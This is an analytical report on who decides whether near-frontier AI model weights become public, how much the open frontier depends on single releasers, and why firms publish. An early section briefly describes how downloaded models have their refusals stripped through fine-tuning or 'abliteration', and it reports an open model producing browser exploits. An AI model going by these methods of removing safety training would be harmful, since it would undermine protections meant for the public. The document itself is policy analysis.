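# How a few firms and states decide whether near-frontier AI weights become public

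## Open weights and who decides to publish them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of these numbers, often more than a trillion, which hold nearly everything the model learned. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, while everyone else has to rely on someone to run it for them.

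Some developers put a model's weights on the internet for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Others sell access to closed models, whose weights stay on the developer's own servers or those of a licensed host. A near-frontier model is one within about a year of the best publicly available model on some stated measure. Few organisations have the money, chips and staff to train one, and fewer still publish the weights. One firm's change of mind, or one government's order to a firm, can therefore change what the rest of the world can download.

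"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, point out that open source traditionally includes the code and the data as well. Most developers of "open" AI models withhold the training data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still use or misuse it, because running and altering a model take only the weights. A model whose licence forbids certain uses is still open-weight, because the licence does not technically prevent anyone from using the weights in those ways.

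### What a download allows

When someone uses a closed model, their text goes to the developer's servers, which send back an answer. The developer can log the request, screen it with a second model, refuse it, or close the account. These controls are separate from the model's weights. The developer also trains the model to turn down certain requests, and that training is part of the weights.

The developer's outer controls no longer apply once the weights are published, because a downloaded model runs on its user's own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. The trained refusals are still part of the model, but the user can remove them. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples that shifts the weights a little. The same procedure a hospital might use to adapt a model to its style of clinical notes can also teach the model to stop refusing.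 Another method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights so that the pattern no longer arises. Neither method takes much money or expertise. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, including hundreds made from a single OpenAI release. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. In an earlier report, the same three researchers cite work in which harmless-looking fine-tuning had this effect, and standard tests often failed to detect it.

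Developers can try to make the refusals harder to remove. Meta, for instance, gave its latest open-weight model extra safety training because the weights would be public. Researchers have also proposed tamper-resistant designs and "unlearning", which tries to erase hazardous knowledge from the model. Critics object that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined user, though Özcan and colleagues think it too early to dismiss them.

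### Why nobody can take weights back

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Model weights are files that people can copy once they are published. If the developer deletes the original page, existing copies still run, and their owners can post them elsewhere. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch.

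With hosted access, by contrast, a developer that learns its model is helping people break into hospitals can change the model or its filters for every user by the next day, or shut the service down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, argues that a developer that publishes its weights can no longer revoke access, update guardrails or prevent misuse, according to a summary in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Defenders of open weights accept this premise. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

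A developer that withholds its weights today can still publish them next month, but it cannot recall them once they are public. This gives an undecided developer a reason to wait, though waiting has its own drawbacks. Withholding weights also does not guarantee control over them. The letter's signatories add that closed models "can be breached", and if a thief posted stolen weights, the developer could not recall those either.

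### The choices between open and closed

Developers have found several ways of publishing less than everything at once, the mildest of which is delay. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, put its Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own paid service on 23 October 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had promised the full weights by 4 November, and Moonshot kept that promise. For those twelve days, customers could use the model only on Moonshot's terms, and Moonshot could still have called off the release. A delay that short leaves time to notice a glaring problem in use, but hardly enough to study a subtle one.

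Alibaba has gone further by withholding the weights of its current flagship, Qwen4-Max. Customers can use the model only through the company's cloud service and apps, Stan (2026) reported on 16 November in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba plans to release the weights of the small and mid-size Qwen4 models in turn, according to *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, a Chinese news brief from TMTPost. The better a developer's small models are, the less it holds back by keeping only the flagship closed, and small models can be very good. In the previous generation, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model ("parameter" is another word for a weight) scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, while the flagship, nearly ninety times its size, scored 58.

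A developer can also publish the file and restrict its use by licence. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October under its own licence, which let many developers use the model free of charge on "limited commercial terms" (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The licence for Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's August flagship, shows what such terms can require. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model, and a company that earns over $50 million a year from hosting it or from building coding assistants on it needs a separate agreement. Such terms bind large firms with legal departments but do little to restrain anyone else. Özcan and colleagues recount that Meta's earlier licences prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway. A licence therefore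 seems a workable way to protect revenue, but it is close to useless as a safeguard.

Size also limits who can use published weights. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* observes that few teams can run the model themselves, as it has 2.4 trillion parameters. Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion, takes up 2.22 terabytes at full precision and 626 gigabytes in its most compressed form, according to the file sizes in TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory. At the same ratio, Qwen3.8-Max would need about 4.8 terabytes, or 1.4 compressed. It uses only some 4 percent of its parameters for each word-fragment it processes, which saves computation, but the machine must still have all of them readily accessible. Meta advertises that two top-end Apple desktop computers, with about a terabyte of memory between them, can hold the 816 billion parameters of Muse Spark Open, but Qwen3.8-Max would not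 fit on them even when compressed. Alibaba also trimmed the public version, which handles only text and lacks the paid version's million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

The size of a near-frontier model is a bigger obstacle for hobbyists than for organisations. Any cloud company can download the weights and rent out access, so users who cannot run the model themselves can still choose among hosts and privacy terms. A well-funded criminal group or an intelligence service can rent or buy the machines needed to run it.

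### Who publishes, and who does not

By early December 2026, about ten developers, most of them Chinese, had released strong open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among these models on 3 December, about three months behind the closed frontier by its measure, and Amazon's Ergo first among the American ones. The order depends on the test. In the comparison Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi leads by 77.9 to 74.2 on the public coding test DeepSWE, and Ergo leads by 65.4 to 58.6 on Amazon's private coding test.

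| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight model | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | by October 2026 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | by October 2026 |
| StepFun | China | Step 5 Preview | by October 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | December 2026 |
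| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss | 2025 |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | by October 2026 |

The entries for DeepSeek, Xiaomi and StepFun are less certain than the others because they are based on *Best Open Source LLMs (2026)*, a developer's personal blog that draws on independent leaderboards.

Some developers in the table do not publish their best models. Moonshot does, but as of November Alibaba does not. Muse Spark Open is a model Meta already offered as a hosted service, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) makes clear, and Meta keeps its stronger Muse Wonder closed. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta attributed the decision to keep the stronger model closed to security and performance. He said the company generally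 does not open its most advanced technology but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. OpenAI's GPT-6 models are closed, and its open model, gpt-oss, is now old. Google publishes the small Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed. Anthropic keeps all its Claude models closed, including Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's ranking overall.

No common standard governs these choices. Özcan and colleagues write that the decision to publish models' weights "rests solely on the judgment of their developers". "Solely" is a little strong, since the EU's AI Act places requirements on any model it classes as a systemic risk, whatever the licence. They give the example of gpt-oss, which OpenAI postponed in July 2025 for more safety tests. OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, to test how dangerous a hostile user could make it, and concluded that it was not substantially more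 dangerous than models already available. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without publishing a comparable evaluation. They may have run one privately, but outsiders had no way to tell. OpenAI's standard also changes over time, because every new release raises the level of danger already available, and with it the level that the next developer can call acceptable.

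### Two fears

The main worry about open weights is that they will spread dangerous abilities to people who mean harm. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei writes that powerful models may help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that open weights potentially raise that risk because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. He worries most about biology, because a capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei does not ask for a ban, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if a developer trains its model not to hack, anyone in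 the world can download it and train it to hack.

There is already some evidence for the fear that open-weight models will help people carry out cyberattacks. When a browser maker fixes a security hole, the repaired code is often public before users receive the update, and an attacker who understands the fix can work out what the hole was. In October 2026 researchers had Z.ai's GLM-5.3 try this with Firefox. According to Epoch AI's summary in *Open-weight models*, the model produced working attacks against six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed one click from the victim. Epoch estimates that closed models were six to seven months ahead in cyber skills, so they can presumably do the same, but their developers can monitor for this use and cut off access. Z.ai cannot do that when people run its model on their own computers. The evidence for biological risk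 is much weaker, and the concern there is based on what future models may be able to do.

The signatories of the July letter have the opposite fear, that they will lose access. They do not want to be "locked into a single provider" or lose the knowledge they have built up around a model. They want to keep their data on their own machines and adapt models to their own work. They also argue that relying on a handful of closed models would leave critical technology in few hands, with few points of failure, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei disputes this last claim. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour the attacker, and wants tests before release to settle the matter. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists more everyday needs, including analysing sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing. Astral Codex Ten,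 which declares itself neutral on open weights, grants that they are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and that this could be the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of copying American ones. A government can forbid companies to use a model, but neither it nor the developer can make existing copies stop working. The developer can, however, withhold the weights of later models. A company that built its products on Qwen3.8-Max can keep running it for as long as it likes, but has to become Alibaba's customer to use Qwen4-Max.

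## How much the public frontier depends on one releaser

When Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026, the best model that anyone could download was still Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had also withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model would have been weaker. The effect of withholding a model depends on what other developers have already published, and anyone with a score for each model can estimate that effect.

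### How to measure the dependence

The open frontier is the capability of the best open-weight model at a given date. If c(m) is the score of model m, the open frontier at date t is

F(t) = the maximum of c(m) over all models m whose weights are public by date t.

Only the top model counts. A developer can publish fifty good models without moving F(t), and because nobody can take weights back, F(t) can rise or stand still but never fall. To see how far it depends on developer i, one removes everything that developer has published, takes the maximum of what remains, F₋ᵢ(t), and subtracts:

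Dᵢ(t) = F(t) − F₋ᵢ(t).

A developer with a D above zero is pivotal. The same calculation works for a group of developers, such as all the Chinese labs. It should remove all of a developer's models, not only the best one. In January 2025, removing DeepSeek-R1 alone would have left DeepSeek's own V3 as the best open model, while removing all of DeepSeek's models would have left Microsoft's Phi-4, which was two points weaker.

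Points on an index mean little by themselves, so the drop from the leader's score to the runner-up's needs converting into time. For a past leader, one can count the days until another developer published a model that scored at least as high. For a current leader, that date isn't known yet, so one can instead measure the time between closed models first reaching the runner-up's score and first reaching the leader's. This expresses the gap in months of closed-model progress, but doesn't predict when the runner-up will catch up.

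All of this needs a score that stays comparable over years. A single test can't provide one, because models soon answer nearly everything on an old test and can answer almost nothing on a new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which places the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one scale. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. The Progress Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses a similar technique, item response theory. The same company's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of current tests, which the company replaces from time to time. These indexes use different scales, so a point on one does not equal a point on another.

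### Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot in the lead

The first three rows of the table use Epoch AI's scores as of May 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer, so its November row uses the Intelligence Index scores in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, and its December row uses the Progress Index scores that Raschka collected.

| Date | Index | Best open-weight model | Best without its developer | Drop | Best without any Chinese lab | Drop |
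|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | ECI | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), 129.1 | Mistral Large 2, 127.6 | 1.5 | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.1 | 0 |
| January 2025 | ECI | DeepSeek-R1, 139.9 | Phi-4 (Microsoft), 131.2 | 8.7 | Phi-4, 131.2 | 8.7 |
| April 2026 | ECI | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot), 151.6 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai), 149.9 | 1.7 | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI), 140.8 | 10.8 |
| November 2026 | Intelligence Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), 46 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 33 | 13 | Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines), 31 | 15 |
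| December 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), 337 | Ergo (Amazon), 323, or better | 14 at most | Ergo, 323 | 14 |

Meta was the best-known publisher of open weights in 2024, but the public frontier depended little on it. Mistral released Large 2 one day after Llama 3.1 405B and scored 1.5 points lower. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap almost entirely, so Meta may not have led. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed Llama's score on 19 September, 58 days after Meta's release. The licence makes some difference. Mistral allowed only non-commercial use, so without Llama, a company that respected the terms would have had to use Alibaba's older Qwen2-72B, which scored 3.3 points below Llama.

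DeepSeek's lead in January 2025 was much larger, and in this case the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. The lead lasted three to six months, which is about as precise as the evidence allows. On 29 April, 99 days after R1, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 0.13 points lower, effectively a tie. A strict match came only with Alibaba's July update, 186 days after R1. Neither date is a reliable end point for the lead, because Epoch had scored the April model about four points lower in an earlier version of its table.

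In mid-November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's list of open-weight models by 13 points. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Thinking Machines, Xiaomi and InclusionAI each had a model scoring between 30 and 33. The public frontier may depend less on Kimi than this gap suggests, because the list includes Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model but not the far larger Qwen3.8-Max.

Amazon then published Ergo on 1 December. By Raschka's count, closed models had reached the score of Moonshot's Kimi 93 days before 3 December, and Ergo's score 177 days before. Without Moonshot, the open frontier would have been at most 84 days further behind closed models.

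The lead also changed hands quickly during 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied at 54 points in late April, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. All three had come out in the same week, and none of their developers was pivotal on that index. By mid-June, GLM-5.2 had made Z.ai pivotal by seven points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that in July Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which scored six points more than GLM-5.2 had in June, and promised to release the weights by the 27th. If Moonshot kept to that date, Z.ai led for about six weeks.

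A leader seems to be pivotal for weeks or months, and none in these data stayed irreplaceable for a year. If a leader stopped publishing for good, the runner-up's releases would set the open frontier. The frontier would reach each level somewhat later, but the delay would not keep growing unless the runners-up also fell further behind.

### Without the Chinese labs

Removing all the Chinese labs would affect the public frontier more than removing any one of them. In July 2024, it would not have lowered the frontier at all. In January 2025, it would have lowered it by 8.7 points, the same as removing DeepSeek alone, but the gap would have lasted longer because Alibaba could no longer have filled it. The first non-Chinese open-weight model to pass DeepSeek's R1 on Epoch's index was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 5 August, 197 days after R1.

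In April 2026, gpt-oss-120b was still the best non-Chinese open model with an ECI score, almost 11 points behind Kimi K2.6. Chinese open models had passed its level in May 2025, so removing them would have set the open frontier back by nearly eleven months. Removing only Moonshot's models would have lowered it by 1.7 points. The eleven-month figure may be too high, since Epoch had no score for Google's new Gemma 4. The gap also probably closed in less than eleven months. Meta's Muse Spark, then available only as a hosted service, scored 155.1 in April, above Kimi K2.6. Meta published the weights of a later version in October, so an American open model had presumably reached Kimi K2.6's level within six months.

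*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 study of 17 benchmarks by the people who run the machine-learning test WeirdML, also supports this reading. Its results were basically the same back to Llama 3.1 when the only open models included were Chinese. For those two years, the open frontier would have been nearly the same with only Chinese labs' releases.

No single releaser looks indispensable, because the others are close behind. That protects users if one firm changes its policy, but not if something affects all the firms at once, such as a government order.

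On Raschka's figures, losing every Chinese lab would have set the public frontier back by about three months in December, and by more without Amazon's Ergo. Yet Amazon's own D is zero as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead, because removing a runner-up doesn't lower the maximum. D is also zero for firms tied for the lead. In April, Moonshot and Xiaomi each had a D of zero on the Intelligence Index, but removing both would have lowered the maximum by two points. It is therefore worth computing the drop for plausible groups as well as for single firms.

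### Few releases move the frontier

Most open-weight releases do not surpass the best open model already available. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) examined 324 open-weight models listed on Artificial Analysis' site in June 2026 and found that only 23, or 7 percent, had beaten every earlier open model. The exact number depends on the index used to compare models, which is noisy for the weak models of 2023. Solar Mini, an early model, qualified by its score, but yaroslavvb removed it by hand because stronger open models already existed when it came out.

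The other 93 percent have other uses, since many are small models that run on cheap hardware or versions for a particular job. But they would not have replaced the leader for someone who needed the most capable model available.

Use is concentrated too. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, notes that many more firms publish open weights than sell serious closed models (it counts four), but it calls the adoption of open models "brutally concentrated". The number of publishers is therefore weak evidence of how many could stop releasing models without much harm to users.

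### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. That equals 8 ECI points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous estimate was three months and 7 points. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found a lag of 3.4 months in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills alone.

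Raschka measured how far behind several major models were on the day their weights came out. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. The estimates disagree partly because they measure the lag on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 on 3 December, though the model hadn't changed, because the lag grows by a day for each day without a better open release. An average over many months is therefore usually longer than a release-day figure.

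The choice of index can matter more than that, and can easily make the lag for a single model wrong by a factor of three. Raschka's 71-day lag for Llama starts at the release of GPT-4o. On Epoch's scores, GPT-4o was 0.14 points worse than Llama, so the first closed model to match Llama was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag shrinks to 33 days. In the earlier version of Epoch's table, GPT-4o was slightly ahead. For DeepSeek-R1, using Epoch's scores cuts the lag from 130 days to between five and seven weeks, because the first closed match becomes OpenAI's o1 instead of the preview version released three months earlier.

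*How far behind are open models* measures the lag at many score levels instead of relying on one match. For most benchmarks, it sets a threshold at every 5 percent of the score and measures the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. About 110 such crossings give a lag of four to six months on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The researchers suspect that open-model developers fail to filter test questions out of their training data, train towards the tests, or both.

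Some of the difference may come from the way people run private tests. To keep their questions secret, several testers run Chinese models through outside hosts that promise not to store data, and a faulty set-up at a host can lower the score. Closed developers have also had more contact with some "private" tests than open developers have. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Both problems would make the lag look longer than it is. The study nevertheless suggests that the lag on real work is even longer, because the big closed labs have more business customers to learn from, but it labels this as speculation.

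Studies also disagree about the trend. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. yaroslavvb found nearly the reverse, with the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and more recently ranging from about two to three and a half months. He scored old models on an index of hard tests from 2026, on which early models all do badly. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* instead divides the history into eras and judges each by the benchmarks that mattered at the time. The first study's result looks somewhat sturdier because its public and private tests share no questions and show the same trend, but its 2023 and 2024 data come partly from developers' own scores.

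These methods can measure a lag only after an open model reaches a threshold that closed models have already crossed. A sudden stall in open models would therefore take months to appear in the benchmark study's results. All the estimates also start from the day the public could use a closed model, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Whether benchmarks flatter open models

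Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Four days later, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, which bases 60 percent of the score on private questions or held-out answers. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and Kimi fell to 46, widening the gap from 3 points to 12.

The subjects also changed, so leaked questions don't explain all of this. A new set of scientific tasks, Terminal-Bench-Science, makes up 15 percent of version 5. In Amazon's runs of those tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 61.2 and Kimi 35.7. If Artificial Analysis got similar scores, that test accounts for nearly 4 of the 12 points.

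Amazon's coding results support the same conclusion. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on the public test DeepSWE, but lost by 58.6 to 85.3 on tasks from Amazon's businesses that Amazon had kept out of training. The second result calls for caution because Amazon chose those tasks and was promoting a competing model, though it had no obvious motive to favor Anthropic. On the same tasks, Kimi beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, by about three points. That suggests Kimi was less than seven months behind on these tasks when its weights came out, a smaller gap than the eight to ten months in the benchmark study.

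Kimi also ranks lower in actual use than on benchmarks. Agent Arena ranks models by estimating how well they do from signs in real users' sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models and 13th overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

Four months is therefore probably too short an estimate of the lag on unfamiliar work, and roughly six to nine months seems more likely. The effect on D is less clear. If every open developer's scores are inflated by the same amount, the gap between first and second place stays the same. But if one developer trains towards the tests more than the others do, it can look pivotal when it isn't.

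### One maximum for many uses

A developer can be pivotal for one kind of work and replaceable for another. In Amazon's comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7 on Terminal-Bench-Science, 14 points ahead of Amazon's Ergo, and no other open model reached 6. Before Ergo came out, losing Moonshot would have removed most of what open models could do on that test. Ergo led on Amazon's private coding tasks, so Amazon was the pivotal developer there. Someone worried about attacks on hospitals should compute the maximum from tests of cyber skills, because a general index may point to the wrong firm.

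The most capable model is also not necessarily the most used. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis listed 29 hosting offers for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 26 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 18 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi's weights had been public for only about two weeks, which explains some of the difference, but its size probably discourages hosts too. The files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, according to 问舟.

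Many users don't need the most capable model. A programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models* had access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and sometimes chose Qwen because its limits made them pay closer attention to the code. That programmer would be affected if Alibaba stopped releasing small models, but not if a Chinese flagship model disappeared.

Finally, the subtraction assumes that the other developers would have published the same models without the leader, which is often untrue. Along with R1, DeepSeek released a model built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama and trained further on R1's answers. That model could not have existed in the same form without Llama, but it stays in Epoch's table when Meta's entries are removed because it is listed under DeepSeek. Developers also learn from one another's published methods. The runner-up's score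 is therefore likely to be too high, and D too small, at least when others build on the leader's work.

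## What a firm gains and loses by publishing weights

Training a near-frontier model costs a lot of money. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila, cite an estimate of around $200 million for an open-weight model in 2026. Charging for access is the obvious way to earn that back, so a firm that gives the weights away presumably expects something else in return. Its choice can be written as an inequality. The firm publishes if

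A + T + R + C + H > S + K + L + M.

The gains from publishing weights are wider adoption, trust among buyers who would refuse the firm's own service, easier recruitment, sales of complementary products such as cloud computing, and the use of other firms' hardware. The losses are service revenue, help to rivals, legal liability and misuse. Each gain or loss is relative to selling the same model as a closed service. Outsiders can't put reliable numbers on most of them, and some overlap, since adoption helps the firm only if it later brings in customers, staff or influence. But firms' statements and actions show roughly which ones matter to which firms.

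### What the firm gains

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek released R1. Zixuan Li, who directs product strategy at Z.ai, said in ChinaTalk's interview *The Z.ai Playbook* that R1 had shown a firm could become famous by publishing its model and still earn something from its hosted service. Li advised expanding the market first and then taking a share of it.

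Li also said of foreign buyers that "people will not use your API", the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model. American companies want their data stored in the United States. With published weights, they can keep it there by running the model on their own chips or through an American host such as Fireworks. One of the interviewers, the American researcher Nathan Lambert, said he couldn't sign up for an API like Z.ai's at work, though he uses several Chinese models when training his own. Z.ai therefore loses few sales to these customers by publishing its weights, because most of them would never have bought its hosted service.

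Publishing a model's weights doesn't settle every doubt about whether to trust it. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Stanford computer scientist James Landay warns that outsiders may not know what went into a model and advises organisations to be cautious when they can't examine its origins.

Open models can be widely adopted, but firms find it hard to make money from that adoption. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, according to Kotasthane and colleagues, and developers have built more than 200,000 other models on them. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model. Yet in *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese developers still relied on indirect ways of earning from their open models, and thought it unclear how lucrative these would be.

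The evidence on recruitment is more circumstantial. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that contributing to open source "earns us respect", and Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at Chinese labs see publication as a way to gain credibility abroad. Li said that Z.ai can't pay as much as ByteDance or Alibaba, and that many of its PhD students regard its GLM models as their biggest achievement. Such people probably value a model more if the whole field can examine it, but none of this shows how many researchers a firm would lose if it stopped publishing weights.

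Complementary sales matter most to firms with a cloud business. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open source "will drive demand for AI", including demand for the computing that Alibaba rents out. He contrasts companies like Alibaba with pure model developers, who struggle to make money from open source. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers building on free Qwen models, but demand for AI computing was rising everywhere, so it is unclear from the revenue figure how much the free models added. Firms without a cloud business sell other things. Z.ai offers a coding subscription, and DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies.

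### Using other firms' computers

Running a popular model takes far more chips than many small developers have, and American export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets a firm "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American. Tencent Tech's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始"海外收租"了* counted at least ten outside hosts for K3 by late August. Many of them ran the model on their own chips, so Moonshot didn't have to pay for the computing their customers used.

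Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that scarce computing explains much about why firms publish weights. If it did, they argue, firms short of chips would publish and firms with plenty would stay closed. When they wrote, in August 2026, Alibaba had the largest stock of AI chips in China and was also its most prolific publisher of weights, while several smaller start-ups had tried to charge for access before giving in and publishing. Meta published too, though it faced no export controls. They also cite reports that Chinese cloud companies had idle capacity.

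Their argument counts against scarcity as the general explanation, but scarcity could still be one firm's reason. Idle chips at a cloud company don't help Moonshot unless it can afford to rent them. Three months later the pattern looked more like the one they had said was missing, when Alibaba, which had plenty of chips, withheld Qwen4-Max and Moonshot, which had run short, published Kimi K3.1 Pro. The K3 shortage can't have caused that release, since Moonshot had promised the weights when it launched the model, though it may have expected the shortage. Chan's view that limited computing makes open weights more attractive but doesn't fully explain them fits the evidence best.

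### What the firm gives up

Once the weights are public, the firm's own service has to compete with everyone else who can run the model. Li said customers often ask why they should pay Z.ai when they could deploy the open version themselves. Z.ai tries to give them a reason by offering faster responses and extras such as search.

This competition hasn't destroyed service revenue. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a comparison of Chinese licences, reports that Z.ai raised its API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and usage still grew by 400 percent. DeepSeek raised the peak-hour price of V4-Pro by 350 percent while keeping the MIT licence, which lets anyone host the model commercially for free. Demand was growing fast, so both firms might have earned more with closed models.

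Moonshot AI has tried to recover some of the lost revenue through K3's licence. Any company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates have total revenue, from any source, above $20 million over any twelve months. Huxiu points out that a cloud giant therefore needs an agreement before its first sale, while a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from hosting models is exempt. The technology blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. But SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent host, took in only about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the threshold.

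The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* describes early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over a share of up to 30 percent of their revenue from the model. Some smaller platforms have already signed similar agreements, according to Tencent Tech. If the large clouds agree, Moonshot would earn money when K3 runs on other firms' chips, which would shrink S and keep H. The US government could prevent this by blacklisting Moonshot, as the Treasury Secretary has suggested.

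How much S is worth also depends on what customers would pay for a closed model. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, then widely thought the most advanced model on sale, made up only 6 percent of the tokens (word fragments) that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of what they spent on its models. Fortune infers that many businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. The figures may understate demand, because Fable 5 was new and the US government had briefly suspended foreign access to it. Still, if even the leader finds it hard to charge a premium, a firm in fifth place probably gives up less by publishing.

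Rivals can study published weights, build on them and train their own models on the outputs. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, compares Chinese labs to a "study group" whose members all build on each other's releases. Liang thinks a firm gains little from secrecy anyway, because a closed model's advantage is temporary. If rivals would catch up within months, K is the value of those months. Publishing can also hurt a closed rival, because a free model of similar quality forces the rival to charge less, which leaves it less money for research.

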